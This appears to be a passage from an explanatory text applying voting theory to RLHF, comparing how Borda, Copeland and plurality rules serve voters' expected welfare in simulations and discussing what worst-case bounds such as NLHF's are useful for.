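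Random electorates are more useful for comparing rules. Caragiannis and Fehrs cite Boutilier and colleagues' result that, with independent values, the rule with the highest expected welfare gives each option points according to its rank. For uniform values, a person's k-th choice among m options has an average value of (m + 1 − k)/(m + 1). This falls by the same amount from each place to the next, so Borda maximizes expected welfare. In the earlier four-option election where Borda's classical loss was infinite, the winner was everyone's second choice. Under uniform values, its expected value would be 0.6, and no other option's could be more than about 0.53.

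### Simulated voters

Political scientists have long simulated elections to estimate how well voting rules serve voters on average. Their usual measure is the share of the possible improvement over a random winner that a rule achieves:

(E[winner] − E[random option]) / (E[best option] − E[random option])

A rule that always finds the best option scores 100%, and one that does worse than chance scores below zero. The score doesn't change if you add a constant to all utilities or multiply them all by the same positive number. It therefore avoids the difficulties with the zero point and the unit, but it still requires comparing utilities between people.

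Robert Weber introduced a version of this measure in 1977. He found that with two candidates, random utilities and a very large electorate, a majority vote achieves 81.6% of the possible gain. Ignoring how strongly voters prefer a candidate therefore loses some welfare even in a typical random election, but much less than in the worst one.

In 2025 Wesley Holliday and Eric Pacuit compared 36 voting methods in a large simulation in which voters and candidates had positions in a space. Borda and methods that elect any candidate who beats every other candidate in a head-to-head majority vote gave the highest expected welfare, while plurality did significantly worse. This reverses the classical worst-case ranking, which puts plurality above Borda.

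The simulations give some reason to expect that RLHF, which ranks by Borda score, often serves people reasonably well. But they cover elections with candidates in a common space, where the triangle inequality rules out many of the populations for which RLHF does worst. They also leave out features of language models that can hurt RLHF, such as a comparison distribution μ that differs greatly from the reference policy.

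### Can voting axioms explain RLHF's success?

Xiao and colleagues ask why RLHF works well in practice although it violates basic principles of voting theory. One of these is Condorcet consistency, which requires a rule to rank a response first if it beats every other response by majority. Another is pairwise majority consistency, which requires the rule's ranking to match every majority preference if those preferences form a consistent order. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) notes that the Borda rule lacks pairwise majority consistency.

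Xiao and colleagues explain that developers usually have only one person label each pair. Every win rate in the data is then 0 or 1, so the fit again amounts to Copeland's rule and satisfies both principles with respect to the labels. They call this largely incidental because it results from the cost of labelling. When developers collect several labels for a pair, they recommend majority relabelling.

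This does not show that RLHF follows the majority of the population. In the earlier population, 60% of people rank three responses a, b, c and 40% rank them b, c, a, so a beats each of the others by 60 to 40. If a different randomly chosen person labels each pair, a wins both of its comparisons only 36% of the time, while b wins both of its own 40% of the time. The labels form a cycle in the remaining 24%. RLHF would follow the labels and still rank b first more often than a.

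Real reward models also share parameters across prompts, so one label can affect the scores of many similar responses. This probably reproduces some of the averaging that single labels appear to avoid. Following the majority also does not guarantee high welfare. When the majority has little at stake and chooses without error, a Condorcet-consistent rule must choose A, even though A's average utility is less than half of B's. Broad agreement between annotators remains a simpler explanation for RLHF's success.

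### What a worst-case bound is good for

An average-case result depends on the distribution of utilities it assumes. Developers do not observe users' utilities, so they cannot easily check whether their users resemble a simulated population. A guarantee such as NLHF's holds for every population that satisfies its assumptions, however the utilities are distributed.

If one prompt in 10,000 has a population that causes a large loss, the loss would hardly show up in a study of typical prompts, but it would occur 10,000 times a day in a chatbot that answers 100 million prompts a day. The same people might lose out each time, for example because they use a screen reader or have a rare illness. The worst-case populations are similar, with a small group that cares a great deal and a large group that hardly cares.

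Their exact numbers are much less realistic. The ratio of 2.35 requires the best response to be nearly worthless on average and every vote to be almost perfectly tied. Wojtowicz and colleagues found no strong-minority pattern of this kind in their datasets, and NLHF came close to the highest average welfare in the coffee experiment. These are only a few datasets, and the researchers had to infer or assume the utilities, but the results suggest that ordinary losses are far smaller than the bounds.

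Worst-case analysis has been most useful for finding out why a method fails. The construction behind RLHF's exponential welfare loss does not plausibly describe real users, but it led researchers to the mismatch between μ and the reference policy, which a developer can measure and reduce. A random simulation in which the two distributions matched would not have revealed the problem.

A worst-case bound calculated only for the observed win rates is still cautious, but it excludes populations inconsistent with the data. The possible loss is largest near a tie, so asking for ratings or repeating questions is most likely to be worthwhile when the vote is close.
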